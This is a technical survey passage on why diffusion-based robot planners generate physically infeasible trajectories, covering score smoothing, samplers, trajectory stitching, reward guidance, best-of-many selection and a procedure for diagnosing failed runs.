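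If models are more likely to blend plans that are closer together too, a thin post between two routes is riskier than a wide building. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every blend is a fault in images. Similarly, a path midway between two recorded ones is fine if the floor there is clear.

### How well the smoothing account holds up

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the account by making the score smoother on purpose. They used three Gaussians again and penalised large network weights, which limits how sharply the network's output can change. The stronger the penalty, the more samples fell between the peaks. Training on less data had the same effect. They also derived a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from the region where the data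 lie:

$$p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

Here C is the lowest density on the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the learned score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the bound. The bound shows that some probability must fall in the gap, but the actual amount could be much larger. A sharper score lowers the bound without necessarily reducing that amount. On photographs of hands, where the typical fault is an extra or missing finger, the link was weaker, with score error accounting for 44% of the variation in the number of faulty images.

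Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, argue that the way of sampling matters as well. DDPM is the usual stochastic sampler, which adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. DDIM is a deterministic one that adds none and can skip steps, which makes it faster. Late in denoising, a sample settles onto the line between its two nearest modes and then moves along that line. At the midpoint the pushes from the two modes cancel. A deterministic sample close to the midpoint moves away so slowly that it can run out of steps, whereas fresh noise tends to knock a stochastic sample out. The researchers ran both samplers 100,000 times with the same trained network on a grid of 25 Gaussians:

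| Sampler | Ended between modes | Came near a midpoint late in denoising | Ended between modes after coming near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 7.8% | 9.9% | 73.5% |
| Stochastic (DDPM) | 0.5% | 4.2% | 10.3% |

Giving the deterministic sampler more steps did not close the gap. Ashiq and colleagues present this as a challenge to the smoothing account, because they can derive the trap around the midpoint from the exact score. But they state in their appendix that neither sampler would produce in-between samples with the exact score, because no sample would come near a midpoint late in the process. So samples still need an imperfect score to get near a midpoint, and the sampler then largely determines how many stay there.

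Bouvier and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, which might have caused some of the errors they measured. This could matter for planners such as Diffuser, which adds fresh noise at each step.

Adding denoising steps does not reliably fix the problem either. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2025) found that going from 25 to 100 steps reduced counting errors in simple synthetic images but often did not in images of hands.

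All of these experiments used points or images. The wall-crossing plans in Maze2D are consistent with smoothing between routes, but other causes can also produce such plans.

### Numbers that should agree but come out separately

Each of the 383 transitions in the large-maze plan must satisfy four equations, one for each state variable, for a total of 1,532. Only 772 of the plan's 2,304 numbers are therefore free, namely the four in the first state and the two in each action, and f determines the rest from these. But a diffusion model outputs all 2,304. Bouvier and colleagues point out that Diffuser learns the relationship between states and actions from data, with no dynamics model to enforce it.

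Small, unrelated errors in these numbers can matter more than their size suggests. Suppose that the cart is meant to roll at constant speed, and that each planned position is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The acceleration needed to follow the positions is

$$a_t=\frac{x_{t+2}-2x_{t+1}+x_t}{(0.1)^2}$$

The errors in the numerator combine to √6 × 1 cm, or 2.4 cm, which gives a typical acceleration error of 2.4 m/s². About two steps in five would exceed the cart's limit of 2 m/s², even though the path would look almost perfect on a map of the maze.

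Shifting the whole path 1 cm to one side instead gives the same squared error in position, but it requires no extra acceleration and is harmless unless a wall is very close. Squared error cannot distinguish the two cases because it sums the errors of individual entries and does not measure how neighbouring entries relate.

This fault shows up as small residuals at nearly every transition, or as planned actions that do not lead to the planned next states. A robot that executes the actions open-loop gradually leaves the planned path. Generating actions along with states does not by itself make the states more feasible. In Bouvier and colleagues' quadcopter tests, the model that generated both had larger errors than the one that generated only states.

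The first transition can also be infeasible because the program overwrites the first column with the robot's actual state but leaves the second column as the network produced it. If the program overwrites the first column after the last denoising step, no later step can correct a mismatch between the two.

Bouvier and colleagues say that infeasible plans have mostly confined diffusion planners to fully actuated systems, such as the Maze2D ball and robot arms. A fully actuated system has a motor for every direction in which it can move, so it can directly correct a small error in any direction. A quadcopter is not fully actuated, because it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

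Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, propose that image faults arise when a model adds spurious dimensions to the data manifold, meaning directions in which its samples can vary but real data cannot. The number of fingers on a hand is one such direction. They had people label 128 generated hands and found that the faulty ones tended to have a higher estimated dimension. This explanation fits the cart better than smoothing between modes, which they regard as a partial explanation. The cart's current position and velocity fix its next position, so a model that lets the next position vary has added a spurious dimension.

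### Joining pieces of different runs

A planner can get from A to C by joining pieces of separate runs. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) traces this ability to a local receptive field, meaning that the network computes each state from nearby states rather than from the whole plan. Such a network learns to make neighbouring states consistent without favouring any overall shape for the plan. In the paper's experiments, such a network joined pieces of different runs, while a transformer that received the start and goal directly failed on new combinations.

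Nearby states can look consistent even when no real transition connects them. Suppose a ball reaches B moving east at 1 m/s, but the recorded run from B to C starts with the ball moving north at 1 m/s. The two segments match in position but not in velocity. If the ball can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis, it needs half a second to turn, or five steps of 0.1 s. Turning in one step would take 10 m/s² along each axis.

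Two corridors separated by a thin wall cause a similar problem. Points on either side of the wall have similar coordinates, so a model may connect them even though no recorded run crosses there. In both cases, the plan typically has one bad transition with good ones on either side, whereas sampling states and actions separately produces small errors at every step.

Some planners deliberately generate a long plan by stitching shorter ones together. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows a flaw in the usual ways of combining the short models' predictions. A true score is the gradient of the log density, but the combined updates are generally not the gradient of any function. They therefore do not correspond to any probability density over whole trajectories, even if each short model is accurate, and it is unclear what distribution the long plan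 comes from. The paper traces part of the flaw to a missing term that accounts for how each piece responds to its neighbours at the boundary.

*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) passes information in both directions between neighbouring pieces of a trajectory while they are still noisy. Its planner built routes from nine pieces this way in a giant maze. Passing information between pieces encourages their ends to match, but the method doesn't check the join against f.

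### Longer plans have more chances to fail

If each transition has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that a plan with 384 steps contains at least one fault is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{383}\approx 32\%$$

A 32-step locomotion plan has a 3% chance of containing at least one infeasible transition. To keep that chance below 1% for the long plan, the fault rate per transition would have to be under 0.003%.

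The 32% is only an illustration, because faults in a plan are not independent. A plan that enters a wall may stay inside it for several steps, and an early wrong turn affects everything after it. If faults come in runs of ten, the same average rate of 0.1% per transition means that only about 4% of plans contain a fault. At that rate, the share of faulty plans can be anywhere from 0.1%, if every transition in those plans is faulty, to 38%, if no plan has more than one fault. The rate also varies between tasks, as it seems to between start-goal pairs in the large maze. Measuring the share of faulty plans therefore requires checking whole plans.

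A horizon that is too short can also make a feasible plan impossible. If a Maze2D plan has 384 steps but the quickest feasible route between its fixed start and goal takes 450, the sampler still returns a plan. That plan has to exceed the speed limit or cut through a wall to reach the goal in time. A longer horizon helps only if the model can still plan well at that length. In their work on stitching, Lee and Choi say that diffusion planners often cannot generalise to horizons longer than those in their training data.

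### What the log leaves out

*Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer* (Wang, Oba and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot in a walled garden with a large rock in the middle. People show it how to weed, water and prune, walking around the rock as they work. Later the robot starts from a slightly different place and plans a path straight into the rock.

A log of people walking through a garden with a rock in it contains no paths through the rock, but it may also contain no paths across a patch of open lawn that nobody needed to cross. Because the log contains no collisions either, it doesn't show which of the two gaps is dangerous. If someone removed the rock and people kept walking the same way out of habit, the recorded positions would be identical, so a model trained only on those positions cannot distinguish the garden with the rock from the one without it.

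Wang and colleagues found that a diffusion planner often cut through obstacles in practice, especially when neither the start nor the goal was in the training data. They trained Diffuser on several simulated robot-arm tasks, with and without an obstacle:

| Task | Diffuser's success without an obstacle | With an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 97.6% |
| Push a block | 70.6% | 58.6% |
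| Pick up a block and place it | 92.4% | 46.7% |

These figures measure completed tasks, not infeasible plans, and an obstacle makes a task harder for any method. Still, the large drop for picking and placing is what one would expect if many plans went through the wall.

Thin coverage cannot fully explain the infeasible plans in Maze2D. The log for the large maze is extensive and should include most reachable places, yet Lee and Choi still found plans that cross walls in that maze. Some pairs of distant starts and goals may be rare in the log even if every corridor appears often.

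A fault caused by thin coverage should appear where the plan is far from any recorded state, or when the start and goal are unlike the recorded ones. Adding runs from that area should also make it rarer. However, a blend between two well-recorded routes can occur where the data is dense.

### When a recorded success was partly luck

So far, the next state has depended only on the current state and action, but in many real systems it also depends on chance. For example, a log might show a drone crossing a gap because a gust of wind carried it. A planner can reproduce the whole crossing, including the effect of the gust, but the drone can't control the wind. Whether such a plan counts as feasible is partly a matter of definition, since the transition did happen once, but the drone can't produce it reliably.

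*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), the main paper on this problem, studies return-conditioned models. These models learn from a log which actions preceded a given return, then generate actions conditioned on a high return. In the paper's example, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. One always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 1 only some of the time. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 will sometimes choose the unreliable action, however much data it is trained on.

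Suppose the safe action always earns the reward, the gamble earns it half the time, and the third action never does. A log of 600 choices, split evenly among the three, then contains 200 successes from the safe action and 100 from the gamble. A model that imitates these successes chooses the gamble a third of the time and earns the reward in 83% of attempts, although the safe action would earn it every time.

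That is still better than the recorded agent, which succeeded in 50% of attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves more generally that imitating successes gives a cautious improvement over the recorded behavior, provided that "success" matches what the user wants. The serious failures occur when it doesn't. If another gamble returned 10 once in a hundred tries, a model asked for a return of 10 would always take it and average 0.1, even if a safe action returned 1.

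*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is promising mainly in settings such as deterministic environments with high-quality data. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) tries to condition only on what the agent controls. It argues that grouping similar runs and using each group's average return is not enough, because the groups can still depend on chance events that the agent can't reproduce.

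Fixing the last state at the goal also selects runs that succeeded, including lucky ones, so a planner can have this problem even without a reward. The sign is a plan that passes the feasibility check under one outcome of the chance events but fails under most others, or that works on only some attempts from the same start. This problem cannot explain the faults in the standard benchmarks, because the simulator there is deterministic.

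### Would enough data and a perfect score solve the problem?

One objection is that most of these faults are approximation errors, which more data and larger networks should remove. Aithal and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence for part of this. More data led to fewer samples between the peaks, and sampling with the true score produced none.

But "perfect score" can mean two things. One is the score of the distribution that produced the log, which nobody has. The other is the score of the log itself, which anyone can compute. For a log of runs τ₍₁₎, τ₍₂₎ and so on, the best guess at the clean plan behind a noised one is a weighted average of the recorded runs:

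$$\hat\tau=\sum_j w_j\,\tau_{(j)},\qquad w_j\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tau^i-\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau_{(j)}\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_i)}\right)$$

As the noise falls, the nearest run gets almost all the weight, so the sampler ends up reproducing a recorded run. All its plans would be feasible, but it could never connect A to C.

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies the idea that diffusion models can generate new samples because the network learns a smoothed version of the score. When training points are spaced along a line, smoothing makes the model fill in the gaps between them. This is useful if every point on the line is valid, but if a wall lies in one of the gaps, the same smoothing produces a path through it. Sharpening the score everywhere would therefore reduce some faults but could bring the planner closer to reproducing its training trajectories.

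With a finite log, the network has to estimate what lies between the runs. A larger log leaves smaller gaps, but a finite network still has to represent very sharp changes in the score. Aithal and colleagues also tried another type of diffusion model, which produced far fewer in-between samples, especially with more data, but still produced some.

More data of the same kind also leaves some problems unsolved. It won't show whether an unvisited patch is rock or lawn, and it won't stop a return-conditioned model from generating risky plans. A perfect score for one garden also doesn't apply to another with the rock in a different place. In *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026), two earlier learned planners succeeded in 39.8% and 36.7% of tests in cluttered scenes they had not seen in training. The paper's own planner, which also receives the distance to the nearest obstacle during denoising, succeeded in 65.2%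 but still failed in more than a third.

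## How reward guidance and best-of-many selection favour infeasible plans

The faults described so far can appear before a planner uses any reward. Planners then seek high return in two ways: guidance pushes the sample toward it during denoising, and candidate selection picks for it among finished samples. Either can raise the share of infeasible plans well above the rate the model produces without them.

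### What a guide should compute

Guidance tries to sample from the model's distribution, p_θ, reweighted so that plans with a high return J become more common:

$$\tilde p(\tau^0)\propto p_\theta(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}$$

The guide has to act on noised plans, though, and a noised plan has no single return, because several clean plans could lie behind it. Lee and Choi work out the right push in their paper on manifold projection. Adding noise to the reweighted distribution gives

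$$\tilde p(\tau^i)\propto p_\theta(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{J(\tau^0)}\,\big|\,\tau^i\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the clean plans that could have produced τⁱ. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient splits this into the ordinary score plus the exact guide, ∇ log E[e^J | τⁱ].

Diffuser's return network computes something else. Its training minimises the squared error between its output for a noised plan and the return of the clean one, and the output with the smallest squared error is the average, E[J | τⁱ]. The guidance gap is the distance between the two gradients:

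$$\Delta(\tau^i)=\big\|\nabla\log\mathbb{E}[e^{J}\,|\,\tau^i]-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[J\,|\,\tau^i]\big\|$$

Lee and Choi point out that E[J] is never larger than log E[e^J], so the network underestimates the quantity it should supply. But the sampler uses the slope of the estimate, which can be steeper than the slope of the correct quantity even though the estimate is too low.

Suppose the clean plans behind a noised plan have a return of either 0 or 2, and p is the probability of 2. The exact quantity is log(1 + 6.389p), since e² − 1 = 6.389, and the network's is 2p. Their slopes in p are

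$$\frac{6.389}{1+6.389\,p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2$$

The exact guide is about 2.4 times as strong as the network's guide when the probability p of a good outcome is 0.05, but only 0.76 times as strong when p is 0.5. It is stronger when a good outcome is unlikely but possible because the remaining denoising steps can still reach that outcome. No single guidance scale can correct the mismatch, since the ratio changes with p.

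In this example both guides push the plan in the same direction and differ only in strength. With more than two possible returns, they can also push it in different directions. For example, one change to the plan might raise the chance of a return of 1 by ten percentage points, while another raises the chance of a return of 4 by two points, both by lowering the chance of a return of 0. The first adds more to the average return (0.10 against 0.08), but the second adds far more to E[e^J] (1.07 against 0.17).

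How much this matters depends on the guidance scale ω. The sampler then aims for p_θ·e^{ωJ}, and for small ω

$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\omega J}]\approx\omega\,\mathbb{E}[J]+\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)$$

The network's guide leaves out the variance term. With ω = 0.1, the two slopes in the example differ by less than 10% at p = 0.05. The difference also shrinks towards the end of denoising, when only one clean plan is still plausible and the variance is nearly zero. For the locomotion tasks, Lee and Choi chose ω from values between 0.0001 and 0.3, so the difference may be small in those tasks, depending on the units of the return.

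They also state a lower bound that grows with d, the number of entries in the plan. For some noised plan τⁱ,

$$\Delta(\tau^i)\ \ge\ \frac{c\,\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}$$

with c a positive constant that does not depend on d. For the large-maze plan with 2,304 entries, √d is 48. The bound asserts only that at least one bad point exists. The sampler may never go near it, and the gap at typical points could be much smaller.

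The proof also has a weak step. It requires e^J/E[e^J] − J to have a positive mean, which Lee and Choi attribute to Jensen's inequality. But that mean is 1 − E[J], which is negative whenever the average return E[J] is above 1.

Growth with √d is still plausible in some situations. If the log held just two runs, τ₍₁₎ and τ₍₂₎, with returns 0 and 2, the gap would be

$$\Delta=\left|\frac{6.389}{1+6.389p}-2\right|\;p(1-p)\;\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}{1-\alpha_i}\;\|\tau_{(1)}-\tau_{(2)}\|$$

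and the distance between two runs that differ by a similar amount at every step does grow as √d. So the gap should be worst for a long plan that could still turn into either of two very different routes.

### A wrong guide and an infeasible plan are different things

Lee and Choi also argue that the gap drives samples off the data manifold, and they name inaccurate guidance as the primary cause of infeasible plans. This claim needs its own evidence. In the two-run example, the wrong guide changes how often the sampler picks each run, but the exact score still takes every sample to a recorded, feasible run.

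An exact guide can also increase the share of infeasible plans if the return estimate J overrates them. If p_θ gives infeasible plans zero probability, reweighting leaves them at zero. But if p_θ gives them 2% and J overrates each by 3, reweighting multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, and 29% of the samples are infeasible.

*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* gives a condition for leaving the manifold that does not involve the guide's accuracy. Let D be the distance from the noised plan to the data manifold, f_⊥ the part of the added push that points directly away from it, C the largest size of the score nearby, and R a bound on a curvature term. If

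$$D\,\big(\|f_\perp\|-C\big)>\tfrac{1}{2}R$$

then, for small enough denoising steps, the expected squared distance from the manifold increases. The outward push has to exceed the strongest possible pull back by some margin. A plan may drift outwards under a weaker push too, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The paper's experiment used pushes for safety rather than reward. A ball had to cross the large maze without entering a circular forbidden region near a narrow corner. SafeDiffuser, an earlier planner, corrected the plan during denoising to keep the ball out of that region. In each of 100 episodes, the correction was larger than the score at least once. When a correction was active, the median ratio of correction to score was 78.7. These figures compare the whole correction, not just its outward part, with the score, so they suggest that the condition holds but do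 not establish it.

SafeDiffuser hit walls in 40% of episodes, compared with 26% for plain Diffuser, and succeeded in 36%, compared with 52%. Its planned paths stayed just outside the forbidden region, but the ball entered the region in 23% of episodes, slightly more often than with Diffuser. This would be expected if the ball could not follow the corrected plans. Classifier guidance did not change Diffuser's success or failure rates, which suggests that the guidance was too weak to have an effect.

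There is less evidence that a reward guide does the same. Lee and Choi counted wall-crossing plans in a test that gave the planner only a start and a goal, and they list guidance scales only for AntMaze and locomotion. Their counts therefore don't show whether a wrong return guide causes infeasible plans. A better test would vary only the guide and compare the plans' one-step residuals.

The 6,000-model comparison by Lu and colleagues provides a more direct hint. Users of classifier-free guidance usually rescale the logged returns and request a return of 1. Lu and colleagues found that this could produce unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tuned the requested return for each task, between 0.5 and 1.5.

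### Choosing the best of many

Candidate selection leaves the denoising alone, so each candidate is as likely to be infeasible as any other sample from the model. The trouble comes from the choice. If 2% of samples are infeasible and the value estimate always ranks them above the feasible ones, the robot executes an infeasible plan whenever the pool contains at least one. For N independent candidates, the probability is

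$$1-(1-0.02)^N$$

That is about 64% for the best of 50, and almost 100% for the best of 500.

"Always" is the worst case. The table also includes a milder case, in which the estimates for feasible plans follow a normal distribution and the estimates for infeasible plans follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations.

| Candidates | Infeasible plans always ranked first | Overrated by two standard deviations | Not overrated |
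|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 33% | 2% |
| 500 | >99.9% | 75% | 2% |

If the value estimate marked infeasible plans down instead, a larger pool would make them rarer. Everything depends on how the errors differ between feasible and infeasible candidates. *CriticJEPA* (2026), a paper on ranking actions with learned models, makes this precise. Write the estimate as the true return plus an error, Ĵ = J + e. If the planner picks plan a although plan b is really the best, then Ĵ(a) ≥ Ĵ(b), and therefore

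$$J(b)-J(a)\ \le\ e(a)-e(b)$$

If the value network overestimates every plan by 10, the same plan is still selected. But if it makes that error only for plans that cross walls, the selected plan's true value can be up to 10 lower than the best candidate's. The network's average error on recorded plans is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to use for selection.

The arithmetic also assumes that the candidates are independent, but the bad plans in the large maze seem to cluster in certain start-goal pairs. Diffuser's artifact ratio in that maze, 0.66 with 30 plans per pair, does not depend on this assumption. A value estimate that always ranked wall-crossing plans first would have picked one for about two-thirds of the pairs.

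A value estimate is likely to overrate wall-crossing plans in particular. In Lu and colleagues' maze experiments, the return falls by 1 for every time step, so plans that reach the goal sooner score higher, and a route through a wall is often the shortest. The log contains no failed attempts to pass through walls, so the network isn't trained to give such routes a lower score. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these spuriously high scores and adds a feasibility term to the selection rule to counter them.

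Lu and colleagues tested this effect in their work on action gating, which shares two researchers with the 6,000-model comparison but has a different first author. They gave a Maze2D planner 500 candidates per decision instead of the usual 50, keeping the generator and value estimate the same. In a figure of 100 trajectories, ranking by value alone could select plans that crossed walls or left the maze. When they added a score for how well the first steps of each plan fit the dynamics, the selected plans stayed in the corridors and still took varied routes.

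The picture shows that the failure happens, but the researchers report no failure rate and no matching picture for 50 candidates, so readers can't compare the result with the table above. At the normal setting, the extra score raised the average Maze2D return only from 161.6 to 163.1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). The researchers attribute this small gain to scores already being near the ceiling on two of the three mazes. In AntMaze, the gain was 2.9 points and was significant at the 5% level.

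A clearer measurement comes from robot manipulation. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) used a learned critic to choose among N independent samples from MolmoAct2, a model that controls a robot arm. As N grew, the critic's estimate for the chosen sample rose further above the average, while the actual success rate collapsed. On every task with any successes, N = 4 was already the best setting or tied for best. After checking that they had not reversed the ranking or used the wrong critic, the researchers concluded that larger pools increasingly favour unlikely samples that the critic happens to overrate. These samples were actions, not plans with states, so the failures were bad actions rather than impossible transitions, but the same selection effect applies to plans.

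Large pools can also help. On one medium AntMaze maze, *RAPiD* (2026) reports scores of 7.8 for a single sample, 6.5 for a random choice from 32 and 81.9 for the critic's choice from 32. The robot scores in AntMaze only by reaching the goal, so the critic must have been picking plans that the robot could execute well enough to get there. Finding out whether a given pool size N helps or hurts requires testing the actual generator and critic at different values of N and plotting the executed return alongside the predicted one.

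Improving the generator alone may not help. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a study of driving planners, held the selection rule fixed and trained the generator to propose better trajectories. The best candidate in the pool improved, but the trajectory the rule picked could get worse.

### Guided against ranked sampling

The main evidence that ranking can beat guidance is a comparison by Lu and colleagues (2025). They took their best planner, Diffusion Veteran, and changed only the method for finding high-return plans. They tuned the strength of both kinds of guidance for each task and averaged each maze and kitchen score over 500 episodes. They repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a simulated robot hand, such as opening a door or hammering a nail, with 150 episodes each.

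These planners plan states at intervals, such as every 25 time steps in the AntMaze tests. The table gives normalised returns at the spacing Diffusion Veteran uses.

| Tasks | Steps between planned states | Ranked | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 15 | 163.6 | 107.4 | 93.5 | 37.2 |
| AntMaze | 25 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 68.3 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 83.8 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 52.0 |
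| Robot hand | 2 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

The researchers chose these spacings because they suited the ranked planner. If each method uses its own best spacing, the score for classifier guidance rises to 127.3 in Maze2D, and the scores for classifier-free guidance rise to 57.1 in AntMaze and 88.6 in the kitchen. Ranking still leads clearly in both mazes but falls about five points behind in the kitchen.

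The experiment measured only total return, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so it can't show that guidance makes plans infeasible or that ranking keeps them feasible. Ranking has other advantages that could explain its higher return. It draws 50 plans per decision, while guidance draws one. Its value network also scores finished plans, each of which corresponds to only one clean plan, so the guidance gap disappears. And since the planner replans after every action, a plan with an impossible later section may reduce the return only slightly.

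In some of the less prominent results, ranking plans lowered the score. In AntMaze, with planned states five steps apart, choosing the top-ranked of 50 plans scored 29.6 on average, compared with 41.4 for an unranked sample. On one of the medium mazes, ranking cut the score from 57.0 to 24.2. These drops are hard to explain unless the value estimate favoured bad plans. It is unknown whether those plans were infeasible or merely poor.

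The manipulation experiment in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* reverses the ranking. The critic that failed at choosing among samples worked well as a guide. The paper's explanation is that guidance makes small corrections around the model's usual behaviour, where the critic has training data, whereas selection searches for outliers. Neither method can therefore be assumed safer in general. Applying the same feasibility check to the plans that each method executes would show which is safer for a given system.

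### Subgoals on the wrong side of a wall

In a hierarchical planner, a high-level model proposes a series of subgoals, and a low-level model fills in a short trajectory from each subgoal to the next. Hierarchical Diffuser, which Lee and Choi tested in AntMaze, places its subgoals 15 steps apart.

Two neighbouring subgoals can each be in open floor and still have a wall between them. Suppose they are 1 m apart, the way round is 12 m, and the robot can cover only 3 m in the 15 steps allotted. Each subgoal passes a collision check by itself, but no feasible trajectory connects them in that time. The low-level model receives both as fixed ends and returns a trajectory anyway, so the infeasible transition appears in its output although the high-level model caused it. The same applies to any planner whose planned states are several steps apart. A one-step residual can't be used for such a plan,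 so the check has to test whether the robot can reach each planned state from the previous one within the allotted steps.

Lee and Choi drew 20 plans from Hierarchical Diffuser, and the subgoals often led through maze walls. When they projected the high-level plans towards similar recorded trajectories during denoising, the average score over four AntMaze tasks rose from 55.3 to 86.7, which suggests that bad subgoals had caused many of the failures.

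The size of that gain is uncertain, because their scores for the uncorrected planner are lower than those published elsewhere. On the large maze with varied starts and goals, they report 46.0 for Hierarchical Diffuser without the correction and 82.0 with it, but Lu and colleagues list 83.6 for the uncorrected planner, a figure taken from the literature. On the medium maze, they report 78.7 without the correction and 98.0 with it, and Lu and colleagues list 88.7 for the uncorrected planner, so the correction helps there against either baseline.

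*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* provides a cleaner test of optimising over subgoals. It groups similar recorded states into nodes and connects two nodes if a recorded run went from one to the other in a fixed number of steps. A standard shortest-path search then picks the subgoals. When the search minimised distance alone, the ball completed 80% of its Maze2D runs. When the cost also penalised connections that were rare in the recorded runs, it completed 95–98%, across a wide range of penalty weights. In both cases, every connection appeared in at least one recorded run, but minimising distance alone selected short connections that the low-level model could not reliably reproduce.

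## Tracing a failed run back to the plan, the controller or the world

A ball in the large maze stops against a wall at step 140 of a 384-step plan. The plan may have gone through the wall, the controller may have drifted off a feasible plan, or someone may have closed a gap that was open when the planner sampled the plan. The return is equally low in all three cases, but only the first is a planning error.

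To find out whether the plan, the controller or the world caused the failure, the tester needs a log of the starting state, the whole plan, the commands the motors received, the states the sensors measured and the map the planner used. The tester then reruns the episode in a simulator, replacing one part at a time with a trusted substitute.

### Five reruns

1. Set the simulator to the recorded starting state, apply the planned actions one after another and compare the resulting states with the planned ones. If they match and the planned path is clear on the map, the plan was feasible and the fault lies elsewhere. If they don't match, the planned actions and states are inconsistent, and the one-step residual shows where this begins.
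2. Have the tracking controller follow the planned states and ignore the planned actions. If it stays close, only the planned actions were wrong. That explains the failure if the robot executed those actions directly, but not if it was using the controller anyway.
3. Have the controller follow a recorded run through the same corridors at about the same speed. The real system produced that run, so any remaining error is the controller's own error floor. If the error in step 2 is much larger than this floor, the planned states are the problem. If the floor itself is large enough to put the ball into a wall, the controller is.
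4. Replay the commands that the motors received and compare the result with the sensor log. A mismatch means that the real dynamics differ from the simulator's, for instance because the floor was wet.
5. Compare the planner's map with the scene at the time of the failure and repeat step 2 in both. If the controller gets through in the old scene but not in the new one, the world changed after the planner sampled the plan.

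Suppose a controller follows a recorded run around a corner to within 2 cm. When it follows the plan instead, it stays within 2 cm for 139 steps, then falls 40 cm behind at the same corner. The fault is in the planned states around step 140. If the controller had also strayed 40 cm from the recorded run at that corner, it would be the most likely cause.

The recorded run has to be about as demanding as the plan. If it is slow and straight, the floor will be too low, and a fast but feasible plan will look impossible. For unstable robots such as the half-cheetah, step 1 should replay short stretches, each starting from its own planned state.

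The same method can distinguish a bad model from a bad search. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a non-generative planner that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. It searches over action sequences with a learned forward model. They trained the model on a table where the block stops as soon as the pusher does, then made the table more slippery. On slightly more slippery tables, the planner completed between 4 and 23 of 64 tasks, down from about 34. With exact simulation in place of the learned model, it still completed 44 to 56, down from 60, so most of the loss came from the model. On much more slippery tables, the planner failed even with exact simulation.

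If the robot replans during a run, the plan it was following when it failed may not have caused the failure. The tester should work backwards to the last state from which a trusted planner can still avoid the failure, then test the plan that the robot executed from that state.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a wall that is on the planner's map | The plan crosses the wall | Check the lines between planned states against the map |
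| Replayed actions drift slowly away from the planned states | The planned actions and states don't match | Have the controller follow the states alone |
| The robot leaves the path at the same step every time | One impossible transition | Compute the one-step residual there |
| The robot also strays from recorded runs | The controller | Follow a recorded run at the same speed |
| The plan works in the simulator but not on the robot | Different friction, load or motor strength | Replay the received commands and compare with the sensor log |
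| The robot hits something that is not on the map | The scene changed, or the map was wrong | Rerun in the old and new scenes |
| The robot weaves in front of an obstacle | Successive plans take different routes | Log the side each plan takes, then rerun while holding one plan |
| The chosen plan fails, but another candidate would have worked | Selection | Execute every candidate from the same state |
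| Every candidate fails | The generator, or a start with no way out | Run a trusted planner from the same state |

### What the failures look like

Lee and colleagues published pictures of Diffuser plans that their detector rated worst. These are selected examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

In Maze2D, infeasible plans cross walls or change direction abruptly. An abrupt turn can stay inside the corridor and look feasible, but if it needs more acceleration than the ball can produce, the ball swings wide and may hit the far wall.

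The half-cheetah is unstable in the bad plans, especially when it lands. In the better plans it lands steadily and gets farther. To find this kind of fault, the tester has to simulate contact with the ground.

In faulty block-stacking plans, the arm may jump from its starting position to a different one, grasp a block that lies under others, or switch from one grasped block to another. In some plans, a block and the arm occupy the same space. One would expect the jump at the start when the program fixes the first state and the network generates the second. A real arm can't jump, so it lags behind the plan and may close its gripper before it reaches the block. Grasping a buried block is harder to detect because every joint movement can be within its limits, so the check has to simulate the blocks as well as the arm.

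Other failures happen even though the plan was reasonable. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows an arm failing to open a box in simulated household tasks. The arm carries out the rest of the plan anyway unless it replans, in which case it tries again.

### Why the first few steps matter most

A robot that replans after every action executes only the first transition of each plan, so a 384-step run consists of 384 first transitions. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which steers a walking robot using a depth camera, accounts for this when ranking candidate plans by shrinking the penalty for passing too close to an obstacle by a constant factor with each waypoint. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the penalty at the twentieth waypoint after the first is about an eighth of the penalty at the first.

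The later steps of a plan still influence where the robot goes. If a plan crosses a wall after 50 steps, its first step may be feasible and still take the ball towards the wall. Replanning corrects this if the model samples a route around the wall while the ball can still follow it. In a maze this is often possible, because the ball can stop and turn back.

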